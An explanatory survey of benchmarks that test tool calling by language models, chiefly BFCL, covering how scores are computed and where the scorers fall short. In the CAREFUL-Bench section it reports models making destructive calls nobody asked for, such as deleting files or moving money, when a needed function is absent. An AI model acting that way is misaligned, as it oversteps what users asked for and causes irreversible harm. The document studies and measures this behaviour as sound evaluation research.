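# How BFCL, StableToolBench, τ-bench and ACEBench test tool use by language models

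## What a test of tool use consists of

A language model on its own produces only text. To check the weather, cancel an order or run a calculation, it needs tools, which are operations it can request by giving a name and arguments. Developers also call them functions or APIs (application programming interfaces). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, treat "function calling" and "tool use" as two names for the ability to invoke such operations when a user's request needs them. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, list BFCL, StableToolBench, τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") and ACEBench as popular benchmarks.

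### From request to answer

The model knows a tool only through its description. That description has three parts in the account of Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*: a function name, an explanation in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the arguments. One of their examples from BFCL uses a probability tool, which a developer might describe like this:

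```
name:        calc_binomial_probability
purpose:     probability of exactly k successes in n independent trials
parameters:  n (integer)  number of trials
             k (integer)  number of successes
             p (number)   chance of success in one trial
```

A user writes that a biased die lands on six with probability 0.6 and asks how likely exactly five sixes are in 20 rolls. The model outputs a structured request for the calculation, `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The harness, the code that prompts the model and decodes its calls, runs the function and gets roughly 0.00129. It adds this number to the conversation, and the model then answers that the probability is about 0.13%.

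This small exchange can fail in several places. The model may swap `n` and `k`, write "60%" where the schema requires a number, or produce text that the harness cannot decode. It may make a correct call and then misreport the result. It may also call a tool when it should not. If the only tool available fetched weather data, the correct response to the die question would contain no call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard* includes tests of whether a model refrains from calling tools in such cases, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scoring rule that counts a response as correct when the task required no call and the model made none.

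### Turns and steps

A turn is one user message and everything the model does before the next user message. A step is one output of the model within a turn, usually one or more calls whose results the model then reads. The die question took one turn and two steps, the call and the answer.

A single turn can contain many steps. In an example from Crouse and colleagues, a user asks to book a ticket for a film called *The Avant-Garde Experiment*. The booking tool needs a showtime, which the user has not given. The model takes three steps after this one message. It calls `check_movie_showtimes`, passes the first showtime listed to `book_movie_tickets`, and then confirms the booking. The request doesn't mention looking up showtimes, so the model has to work out that it must do this first.

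In one example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest. The tool also requires a down payment and a loan term, so the model should ask for them. Once the user supplies $8,000 and 60 months, the model can fill in all four arguments. A model that guessed the down payment would produce a well-formed call but a useless answer. The test needs a second user turn to show whether the model would use the reply properly.

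Benchmarks call a test single-turn when the user speaks once and multi-turn when the user speaks more than once. Developer documentation does not always follow this usage. Google's *Intro to Function Calling with Gemini API* uses "single-turn" for a single call to the language model, which would exclude the cinema booking. Together AI's *Agentic function calling patterns* distinguishes "multi-step", for calls chained within one turn, from "multi-turn", for conversations.

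### Parallel and dependent calls

The number of calls is also a poor measure of difficulty unless one knows how the calls depend on each other. Popescu and colleagues represent the solution to a request *x* as a directed graph, *G*ₓ = (*C*ₓ, *E*ₓ), where *C*ₓ is the set of calls and *E*ₓ is the set of arrows between them. An arrow from one call to another means that the later call needs the earlier one's result. The graph for the die question has one call and no arrows.

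When *C*ₓ has several members and *E*ₓ is empty, the calls are parallel. For example, one BFCL task is to play songs by Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and songs by Maroon 5 for 15 minutes on Spotify. The model must call the same tool twice, with the right duration for each artist. Neither call depends on the other's result, so the model can make both in one step.

Dependent calls have arrows. NESTful, a benchmark built around them, contains the request to average all numbers between 6 and 34 that are divisible by 5. Its reference solution, the sequence of calls that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct, runs as follows:

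- add(6, 4) gives 10, the smallest such number
- subtract(34, 4) gives 30, the largest
- add takes those two results and gives 40
- divide takes 40 and 2 and gives 20

The first two calls are independent of each other. The addition needs the results of both, and the division needs the result of the addition. In most settings the model must take several steps, because it does not have the arguments for later calls until earlier ones return. NESTful labels each result, so a model can write the whole chain at once, using labels for values it has not yet seen.

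Models that do well on tasks with one structure can do badly on tasks with another. Popescu and colleagues tested small open models on NESTful and on BFCL's basic single-turn tasks, in which no call depends on another's result. The released instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 93.6% on the BFCL tasks but reached the right final answer on only 34.5% of NESTful's. On NESTful, it usually picked the right functions, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.979. Its F1 for arguments, where it has to put earlier results, was lower, at 0.774. The two benchmarks also differ in subject matter, so dependencies may not explain the whole gap.

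Models' scores can differ just as much on parallel calls. A version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers fine-tuned scored 94.3% on BFCL's simplest single calls and 2.5% on parallel ones, while the released instruction-tuned version scored 93.0% and 87.5%. Both versions are the same size, so training explains the difference better than a limit on what a model of that size can do.

### API-Bank and ToolBench

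Two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern for much of what followed, and they went about it in nearly opposite ways.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built the *API-Bank* test by hand. They interviewed over 500 users and found that needs varied in how many tools a user has and how many calls a request takes. A developer can put the descriptions of two or three tools in the prompt, but hundreds don't fit, so the model has to search for the tool it needs. API-Bank therefore has three levels. In 214 dialogues the model calls tools described in the prompt, in 50 it must also find them with a keyword search, and in another 50 it must plan a chain of searches and calls by itself.

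Engineers spent 98 person-days writing API-Bank's 73 tools. Annotators wrote 400 dialogues and discarded 21.5% of them, leaving 314 dialogues with 753 calls. The average cost was $8 per dialogue. To score a call, the harness resets the databases and checks whether the model's call makes the same queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same result. It scores the model's written replies separately, by how much their wording overlaps with a reference reply. API-Bank is still in use, but Popescu and colleagues treat it mainly as a test of individual calls because most of its tasks need only one.

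*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents ToolBench, a benchmark that draws on 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers publish services for sports results, finance, weather and much else. ChatGPT wrote the instructions, the model's calls went to the live services, and ChatGPT judged whether the model had succeeded. The user gives one instruction, and the model may then make many rounds of calls.

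### Four choices behind every benchmark

API-Bank and ToolBench differ in where their tasks and tools come from, what responds to tool calls, and what determines success. Anyone who builds a test of tool use has to decide these things, as well as who plays the user.

Handmade tools are few, but someone has checked them. A large collection offers more variety, but many of its tools may be unreliable. Qin and colleagues began with 53,190 APIs and kept fewer than a third after filtering for reliability. Generating tasks with a model is cheaper than writing them by hand. Li and colleagues paid about $0.10 per dialogue when language models wrote their training data, against $8 for human annotation, but they kept human annotation for the test. Many later benchmarks combine model generation with human work. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed the databases and rules by hand,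 used GPT-4 to write code that filled the databases, and revised each task by hand after watching a model attempt it.

In the simplest tests, the harness inspects the model's call without returning a result. This makes the test easy to repeat but leaves the model nothing to act on. A program can answer the calls instead, such as a Python function that reads or changes a small database. It gives the same response to the same call every time, though somebody has to write it. Live services are the most realistic option and the hardest to keep consistent between runs. A language model can also imitate a service from its documentation. This method extends to thousands of tools, but the model may give responses that the real service never would. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) reports a significant gap between the behaviour of such imitations and that of real APIs, and trains models on recorded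 requests and responses to narrow it.

The user may send only an opening message, follow a script, or be simulated by another language model. A scripted user's messages are fixed in advance. In the car-loan case, such a user would supply the down payment in the second message whether or not the model had asked for it, so the test could miss a failure to ask. A simulated user is given a role and a goal, and responds to the model's messages. Its replies vary from run to run. A different simulator may also produce a different score, so *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses one simulator for all its runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

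A test can decide success by checking the model's calls, checking their effects or asking an LLM judge. Syntax-tree matching parses a call and compares its function name and arguments with accepted ones, without running the call. A state check compares the database after the model has finished with the state that the reference solution leaves. The model can take any route to that state, but the task must have only one acceptable outcome, and Yao and colleagues wrote their user instructions to guarantee this. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the run and decides whether it succeeded, without a reference call or a database. Qin and colleagues chose a judge because they saw no way to record a single correct path when live data change and an instruction can have countless valid solutions. Their judge agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions.

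These choices constrain one another. A state check needs a program whose state can be inspected, so it does not suit a collection of outside services with inaccessible databases. With a simulated user, the conversation takes a different course each time, so it is hard to justify treating one fixed list of calls as the only correct one. A test that runs no calls cannot follow a model through a chain of dependent calls unless the model writes the chain in advance.

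### The four benchmarks

BFCL comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and was public by 13 March 2024, when Willison (2024) linked to it in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*. The current version is V4, which adds web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to Berkeley's evaluation package. BFCL's parts are built and scored differently. The single-turn tests use functions from experts and outside contributors, and are scored mainly by syntax-tree matching. In the multi-turn tests, the user follows a script and programs answer the calls. *RC-GRPO* (2026) describes a simulated file system, a ticket system and a mock social network. The score for these tests depends partly on a state check. Web searches in V4 go to a live service. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can be close to the ceiling on the single-turn tests while failing the multi-turn ones.

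*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, March 2024), by a team led from Tsinghua University, reworks ToolBench, many of whose live services had stopped responding. It keeps 765 of ToolBench's 1,100 tasks. The user sends one message per task, and an LLM judges whether the model succeeded. In the original version, each tool call gets a stored response if one exists, a response from the real service if it works, and otherwise a response generated by a language model. A March 2025 version, StableToolBench-MirrorAPI, uses models trained to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs.

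τ-bench is the work of Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, which released it in June 2024 with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. After τ²-bench in June 2025, Sierra released the current version, τ³-bench, on 18 March 2026, with new tests of banking knowledge and spoken conversation. A language model plays the customer throughout, and programs answer the calls. The model must also follow a policy, a set of written rules about matters such as which orders a customer may return. The original scoring combines a check of the final database with a search for required information in the model's replies. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks the simulated user can call tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, so the model may have to guide someone else through a repair.

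Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) first released *ACEBench* in January 2025 and published it at a conference that November. There are no later numbered versions. The benchmark contains 2,000 entries in English and Chinese, according to *FAMA* (2026), and divides them into Normal, Special and Agent tasks. Normal tasks compare the model's calls with reference calls, in single-turn and multi-turn settings. Special tasks give the model a faulty or incomplete request and test whether it notices the problem. Only the 50 Agent tasks use a simulated user and check the state that the calls leave behind.

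## BFCL's single-turn tests

BFCL began with single-turn tests, which still make up 3,641 of the 5,106 tasks in version 4, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark. A program checks the model's calls but does not run them.

### Curated and live tasks

The tasks come from two sets. Experts curated the first, which Berkeley released on 26 February 2024. The second, released on 20 August 2024, is called "Live" because its functions and requests come from companies, open-source projects and other users. Both dates are from G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's release notes. The harness contacts no live services for the Live tasks, and EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* lists them under syntax-tree matching, like the curated tasks.

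Live requests vary more in length than curated ones. The longest request in the curated "multiple" category has 229 characters, while the live version of that category includes one with 4,828. Most live requests are still short. Their average length is 149 characters, compared with 121 for curated requests.

Both sets use the same four main categories. These differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it has to make (*Granite Code Models*, 2024). Two more categories test whether the model can tell if it should make a call. The counts come from EvalScope and are for version 4.

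| Category | Functions offered | Correct response | Curated tasks | Live tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one call | 550 | 258 |
| Multiple | several | one call | 200 | 1,053 |
| Parallel | one | several calls | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel multiple | several | several calls | 200 | 24 |
| Irrelevance | none that fits | no call | 240 | 884 |
| Relevance | at least one that fits | a call | none | 16 |

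The name "multiple" is confusing because it refers to the number of functions offered, not the number of calls. The curated simple tasks include 400 in Python, 100 in Java and 50 in JavaScript. Most tasks in the live set require the model to choose one function or decline to call any. Only 40 live tasks need several calls, and the live parallel category is so small that one task changes its score by more than six percentage points.

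How hard it is to choose the right function depends on what other functions are offered. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, took 200 BFCL tasks that offered an average of 2.7 functions, most of them apparently unrelated to each other. They had language models write additional functions similar to the right one, raising the average to 5.6. All nine models they tested, most of them from 2024, lost between 1% and 8% of their original score. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one model called a function that returns the whole league table instead of one that looks up a single team.

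### When the right response is no call

In the irrelevance tests, none of the available functions fits the request. EvalScope gives an example in which the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5. The only available function computes body mass index from a person's weight and height. Because it has a `height` parameter, a model could wrongly fill in 5 and make up a weight. The recorded answer is empty, and any call counts as a failure.

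The score depends only on whether the model makes a call. A model passes whether it works out the area itself, writes that it lacks a suitable tool or gives a wrong area. A model that never called a function would score 100% here and zero in the four main categories, so an abstention score means little by itself. The relevance tests check whether a model declines to make a call when a suitable function is available, but according to EvalScope, the overall score leaves them out.

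Early models did poorly on abstention. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct a score of 45.83% on this part of the original leaderboard.

### Syntax-tree matching

A syntax tree represents a piece of code by its structure. The tree for `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)` has a node for the call, and under it the function's name and the two named arguments. Calls that differ only in spacing produce the same tree. The order of named arguments makes no difference either.

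The matcher works through these checks:

1. It parses the model's output into one or more calls. Output that does not parse fails.
2. It compares the function name with the name in the reference solution.
3. It checks that every required parameter is present.
4. It checks that each value has the type given in the function's description.
5. It looks for each value in a list of accepted values for that parameter.

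According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a true-or-false value must match directly, and list items must be in the right order. When a task needs several calls, the model passes only if all of them are right. A model that got each call right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 81% of four-call tasks.

One of the simple Python tasks, which Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, reproduce, asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 units and a height of 5. The function takes `base` and `height` as integers and has an optional `unit`. The first call below passes. The second fails because its base is a string:

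```
calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)      pass
calculate_triangle_area(base="10", height=5)    fail
```

Some programs convert `"10"` to a number and continue, while others stop with an error. A strict type check is reasonable for a developer who does not know which kind of program the model will call.

The list of accepted values is harder to defend. One BFCL task asks about humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and its accepted locations are "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", which names only the state. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded the request to say "Miami,FL", models wrote "Miami, FL" as the location and failed. According to Patel and colleagues, BFCL ignores punctuation and capital letters when it compares strings, but "Miami, FL" still fails because no accepted value contains both "Miami" and "FL".

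Rewording all 200 requests in this way lowered the nine models' scores from 90.5–97.5% to 76.5–85.0%. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor traced 70–90% of the errors to mismatched argument values, and concluded that most of the failures were the fault of the evaluation. The official tasks keep the original wording, so leaderboard scores may contain far fewer such errors. But the lists of accepted values closely fit that wording, so a developer who rewrites the requests cannot safely reuse the lists. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning, which would accept "Miami, FL" but make the scorer less predictable.

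### Matching in place of execution

Patil and colleagues say function calling is hard to test because it is difficult to decide when a call is valid and to collect varied functions from real use. They argue that matching lets them extend the test to thousands of functions without running any of them, because the matcher needs only a function's description and the accepted answers. A company can contribute a description of its internal booking system without giving every tester access to it.

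The first version used both methods. *APIGen* (2024) gives its size as about 2,000 cases. Some of its tests ran the model's call and checked the result, including the die question in the previous section. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, an adaptation for a UK government evaluation framework, gives that task with its scoring rule, an exact match. Running the call allows more ways of writing an argument. For example, `p=3/5` would give the same probability as `p=0.6`, even if it weren't listed as an accepted answer.

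Calls to outside services were more awkward to run. *Reasoning through Exploration* describes checks on whether the service accepted the request and whether its response had the right structure. Testers also needed their own access to the services. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations* requires at least four API keys for the categories that use them.

The two methods sometimes ranked models differently. In *ChatGLM*'s results, scores on the executed tests rose smoothly with model size, while overall accuracy did not. The executed tests differed in both tasks and scoring method, so either could explain this.

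EvalScope lists 22 categories for version 4, and none of the executable categories is among them. Inspect Evals still includes the simplest executable category but no other part of BFCL, so its scores are not comparable with current leaderboard scores. Version 4 still runs the model's calls in its multi-turn tests.

### Native calling, prompted calling and format

A harness can present functions to a model in two ways. In native function calling, it passes the function descriptions to the model provider's API in a separate field. The provider formats them for the model and returns each call as a structured object. In prompted calling, the harness puts the descriptions in the prompt, along with instructions for writing a call, and parses the model's text. BFCL supports both, so two scores for one model may come from different interfaces. Berkeley's package marks native versions with "FC",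 as in `gpt-4o-2024-11-20-FC`.

Mismatches can occur even with native calling. Some models do not accept dots in function names, so EvalScope has a setting that converts between dots and underscores. Without the conversion, a correct call to `math_gcd` would fail a comparison with `math.gcd`.

The format-sensitivity test in version 4, released on 17 July 2025, measures how much a model's results depend on the format of the exchange. It does not count toward the overall score. Two studies from 2026 suggest how large such effects can be.

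Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, tested models on 300 BFCL tasks with a scorer that expected a JSON object with the keys `name` and `arguments`. A model that chose the right function and numbers could still fail by naming the keys `function_name` and `parameters`. A short instruction that gave only the required format raised Qwen3-8B's score from 58.0% to 79.3% and Llama-3.1-70B's by 65 points, but lowered Qwen3-32B's by 8 points.

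The researchers then rescored some of the outputs with a program that treated the different key names as equivalent but still required the right function and arguments. An instruction specifying the two keys had raised Qwen3-4B's score by 20.3 points under the strict scorer, but it lowered the score by 9.0 points under the tolerant one. All of the model's apparent gain came from writing the expected keys, and its choice of functions and arguments had become slightly worse. Chen, Chen and Kong used their own prompts and scorer, so these figures don't measure errors in official BFCL scores.

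The format of the descriptions also affects scores. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) replaced JSON with TOON, a more compact notation that uses indentation in place of most brackets and quotation marks. They had to use prompted calling because native interfaces fix the format internally. With the descriptions in TOON, Mistral-Small-24B's score on the curated tasks fell from 89% to 53%, even though it still wrote its calls in JSON. No other model configuration of the five tested had a larger drop. Kutschka and Geiger suspect that smaller models were trained on too little TOON.

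### Calls written as code

In August 2026, Patel and colleagues tested a larger change to the interface by running 14 models on 309 single-turn tasks from version 4, once with native JSON calls and once with calls in a Python script. In the script, the model imported stand-ins for the functions and called them with its chosen arguments. Each stand-in only returned the arguments it received, and a scorer compared them with the reference solution. The researchers used their own scorer, so the percentages below are not leaderboard scores.

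| Model | JSON calls (%) | Calls in code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 |
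| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 |

Eleven models did at least as well with code as with JSON. Most of the gains are small compared with the 95% confidence intervals, which extend about four to five points either side of each score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra improved most clearly, by 10.6 points each. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini did far worse with code because they wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a line break, so Python rejected it. The average across all models falls from 78.6% with JSON to 77.0% with code, but it rises from 78.0% to 82.3% when these three are excluded.

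The average rose from 73.1% to 83.0% on live multiple tasks but fell from 85.5% to 71.4% on curated parallel tasks, largely because of the same line-break error. These category figures may be unreliable, because the study reports identical results for parallel and parallel multiple tasks, and counts 24 live parallel tasks while EvalScope counts 16 in the whole benchmark.

The researchers also tried tasks outside the 309. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to make many parallel calls in JSON, it made every call in tasks with up to 70. Its success rate fell to 75% at 72 calls and zero at 100, while its scripts made every call at both sizes. GPT-5.6 Sol made 100 calls in JSON, so the limit does not apply to JSON calling in general.

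Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.8% with JSON and 96.2% with code on 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 dependent calls. This is weaker evidence about dependent calls than it seems, because the stand-in functions returned no real results and the model had to work out the intermediate values in its script. In one task, it computed the circumference of a circle itself and passed the number to the next function. It could not have known the result of a real service, such as a flight search, in advance.

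### How far the scores separate models

Patil and colleagues wrote in a 2025 summary for a general audience that leading models "ace the one-shot questions". The 2026 results are some way short of perfect, but they are of little use for ranking strong models. With JSON calls, ten of the 14 models score between 76% and 87%, and many of the gaps between adjacent models are smaller than the confidence intervals. The ranking also does not match general ability. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 9.7 points with JSON calls but trails it by 27.8 points with code.

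The tests separate small models more clearly, though format also accounts for part of that difference. In Chen, Chen and Kong's JSON test, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model led the 1.7-billion-parameter one by 30 points. When both received the instruction specifying the two keys, the lead shrank to 9 points because the small model improved and the large one got worse.

In version 4, the curated, live and abstention tests each count for 10% of the overall score. A high result on them is still useful to a developer who needs well-formed calls through a particular interface. A gap of two or three points between leading models is weak grounds for choosing one of them, especially as Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found incorrect reference answers, among other faults, in automatically scored tool-use tests, including BFCL v4.

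## BFCL's multi-turn and agentic tests

In BFCL's multi-turn tests, the harness runs the model's calls, so an early mistake can cause later turns to fail. These tests count for 30% of the overall score in version 4. The web search and memory tests, which Berkeley calls "agentic", count for another 40%.

### Four versions of 200 conversations

The multi-turn part has 200 conversations in four versions each, or 800 tasks. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) counts 128 functions in the eight simulated services that these conversations use. A file system, a trading account, a travel-booking service and a car each appear in 50 conversations. The other four services are a messaging service, a social network, a ticket system and a calculator. Many conversations use more than one service.

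In the base version, the reference solutions contain 734 turns and 1,142 calls, an average of just under four turns and six calls per conversation. They use only 81 of the functions, although the other 47 are also available to the model.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, describe a conversation about a car. With nothing missing, the user makes four requests:

1. Convert 60 gallons to litres.
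2. Add 20 gallons of fuel.
3. Start the car, with the parking brake on, the doors locked and the brake pedal down.
4. Check the tyre pressure and, if it is below 33, find the nearest repair shop.

The missing-parameter and missing-function versions each add a turn in which the model lacks something it needs. The missing-parameter version begins with a request to convert "some gallons", and the user gives the number, 60, in the next message. In the missing-function version, the user's requests stay the same, but the harness withholds the door-locking function when the user asks to start the car and supplies it one turn later.

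The long-context version gives the model more text to read. EvalScope lists an average length of 808 characters for the user's messages in both this version and the base version, so the extra text must come from the services. Kovalenko and Redchych ran open models with a limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The text exceeded this limit in 1 to 62 of the 200 conversations, depending on the model, and those conversations counted as failures.

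The user follows a script in all four versions, so the figure of 60 arrives whatever the model has done.

### The check after each turn

The harness keeps two copies of the services. It runs the model's calls on one copy and the reference calls on the other, and compares the two turn by turn. A turn passes if it meets three conditions:

- The model made at least one call, if the reference solution has any.
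- The public state of the two copies is equal.
- Every result that the reference calls returned is among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

The third condition tests lookups. Checking the tyre pressure doesn't change the car's state, so a model that called an unrelated function instead could still leave the car in the right state. It would fail the turn because it hadn't received the pressure.

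The order of calls within a turn does not matter if they have the same effect, but the comparison is strict in other ways. Liu and Han found a task that a model failed because it wrote "32.0 PSI" where the reference solution has "32 PSI". A model can also fail by doing a later turn's work early, because it then has the wrong state for the current turn or no calls left to make in the next one.

A task passes only if every turn passes. If a model gets each turn right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a four-turn conversation with a probability of

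0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

A model would have to get about 94% of turns right to complete 77% of such conversations. This is only a rough estimate, because errors in these conversations are not independent. For instance, Google's Gemma models repeatedly passed the text `'false'` to the door-locking function, which requires a true-or-false value. The doors stayed unlocked, so the engine would not start.

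### What the check cannot see

Extra calls don't lower a model's score unless they leave the public state changed. A model can delete and recreate a file, or read the same inbox four times, and score the same as one that made only the necessary calls.

The check also misses some of the state. The file system stores its current directory in a private attribute, so the check doesn't catch a move to the wrong directory unless a later call reveals it.

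The biggest gap in these tests is that the scripted user doesn't answer the model's questions. If the user asks the model to sell some shares and the model asks whether to go ahead, the turn ends without a call and the model fails the task. Many users, however, would want a broker to check with them before a large sale.

Liu and Han traced the code for the missing-parameter and missing-function versions and found that the checker skips the turn in which something is missing, because the reference solution has no calls to compare against in that turn. These versions therefore don't reward a model for asking questions, although Kovalenko and Redchych describe them as doing so. Berkeley's developers added a check for this turn on 31 October 2024 but removed it eight days later. They decided to test whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information.

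The harness still runs any calls the model makes in the skipped turn, so a guess can affect later turns. In one task, the user asks for 100 shares at $150 without naming the company, and says in the next message that it is Apple. GPT-5.4 asked which stock to buy, placed the order when it was told, and passed. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple and placed the order at once, which produced the right state, but it failed because it made no call in the next turn. When Liu and Han instructed GPT-5.4 to act without asking, it ordered a stock called "PROM". The trading service rejected the order, so the state didn't change, and GPT-5.4 passed again.

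### Measuring the decision to ask

The missing-information tasks have twins in the base version, which contain the same request with nothing removed. Liu and Han used these twins to measure what the official score leaves out. They selected 223 pairs in which the reference solution makes a call that changes the simulated world, such as placing an order or moving a file. They then checked whether each model attempted such a call in the turn in question:

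decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which the model acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

A model that always acts or never acts has a decision accuracy of 50%. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for a decision accuracy of 80.7%, the highest of seven models. Its official score on the same incomplete tasks was 32.7%, the second lowest. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest official score, 58.7%, but came fifth on decision accuracy with 77.1%. The top six models are within five points of each other on decision accuracy, so their exact order means little, but ranking the models by official score clearly gives a different order.

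Liu and Han then told GPT-5.4 in its prompt to act immediately and not ask questions. Its official score rose by 13.5 points on the missing-parameter tasks, 16.0 on the missing-function tasks and 23.5 on the base twins. Its decision accuracy barely changed, because it acted more often on both complete and incomplete requests. Most of the gain came from later turns. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 often asked a sensible question, received the information, and then stopped making calls a few turns later.

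The opposite instruction, to ask before guessing, raised Gemma-4-31B's decision accuracy from 78.5% to 83.0%. But its official score fell from 65.0% to 58.5% on the base tasks and from 39.0% to 33.0% on the long-context tasks, and did not improve significantly in any category. A developer who tuned a prompt to maximise the BFCL score would end up with an assistant that asks less, even when it should ask.

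The reference solutions also contain errors. Liu and Han confirmed 31 faulty tasks by hand, including some with a credit-card expiry year that is off by one. They examined only 151 candidates, chosen because all the strong models had failed them, so other tasks may also be faulty. A separate review of four tool-use leaderboards, including BFCL, found that automatic scorers and human experts disagreed on 18.5% of verdicts.

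### CAREFUL-Bench

Kovalenko and Redchych released CAREFUL-Bench in November 2026 to account for the calls that BFCL's check ignores. CAREFUL-Bench keeps BFCL's conversations and services and adds information about what each function does.

To get this information, they ran every function in the simulators many times and compared the state before and after. They classed the 79 functions that never changed the state as reads and the 49 that did as writes. They also repeated each write to see whether the second call changed anything further. A second attempt to delete a file fails and changes nothing, but a second call to send a message sends another message.

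Whether a write is destructive is a matter of judgement. Kovalenko and Redchych call a write destructive if it cannot be undone or reaches other people, which includes deleting data, moving money and acting in the physical world. The two researchers and two Claude models each labelled the functions independently. They agreed fairly well on the writes (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75). A function counts as destructive if at least one of the four labelled it that way, which gives a total of 24 destructive functions.

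By this definition, 322 of the 734 turns in the base reference solutions contain a destructive call, and none of these calls follows a confirmation. A model that stops to confirm in any of these turns will fail, but not all 322 are mistakes in the benchmark. In many of them the user has explicitly asked for the action, and a good assistant might reasonably just do it. The count also includes the turn that starts the car, because one annotator marked pressing the brake pedal as destructive.

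The scorer works on logs from earlier BFCL runs, so nobody has to run the model again. It replays the conversation call by call, records the state after each call, and compares the calls with the reference solution. A task passes the stricter test if it passes BFCL's own check and has neither of these faults:

- a destructive call that the reference solution does not make in that turn
- a repeated write that takes effect twice, such as the same message sent again

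All 800 reference solutions pass. Kovalenko and Redchych scored 11 open models and two Claude models that are available only through Anthropic's API. The table shows the eight models with the highest official averages over the four versions. The other five scored below 7%.

| Model | Official score (%) | Stricter score (%) | Unrequested destructive calls, base version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1 | 53.6 | 48 |
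| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 17 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1 | 48.4 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 36.1 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 21.9 | 19.8 | 19 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 21.2 | 19.2 | 77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5 | 11.0 | 173 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model specialised for tool calling, beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 5.2 points on the official score but trails it by 5.5 points on the stricter one. The ranking of the open models barely changes between the two scores. Llama-xLAM-2-8B drops most on the missing-function tasks, from 72.0% to 50.0%. When the function it needs is absent, it often calls a destructive function instead.

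Some of these substitutes may be legitimate. For example, if the function for moving files is missing, a model can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original, but the stricter score would count the deletion as unrequested. When Liu and Han replayed such workarounds for their own seven models, between 14% and 24% of the attempts that started from the right state reached the same result as the reference solution. Their models did not include Llama-xLAM-2-8B, so it is unclear how much of its loss legitimate substitutes explain.

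An 8-billion-parameter model leads the official ranking, which is less surprising given how much training on BFCL tasks can raise a small model's score. *RC-GRPO* trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of BFCL's own reference solutions and failed attempts. The model's multi-turn score on a validation set rose from 11.25% to 85.00%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.25%. The four versions of a conversation are nearly identical, so a validation task could easily closely match one in the training data unless the researchers kept all four versions in the same split. A specialised model's high multi-turn score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would handle new services.

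### A user who answers

Kovalenko and Redchych also tested what happens when the user can reply. They wrote a program that looks for questions in the model's text and answers them by fixed rules. It answers yes if the model proposes a destructive action that the reference solution takes in that turn, and no if the model proposes only other destructive actions. If the model asks for clarification, the program repeats the request. Unlike τ-bench's simulated user, the program doesn't use a language model, so it always gives the same answer to the same text.

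Claude Haiku 5.5's average rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. It passed 84 conversations that it had failed with the silent user, and failed 49 that it had passed. The improvement was concentrated in the 101 conversations where the program answered at least once, of which Haiku passed 29, up from 11.

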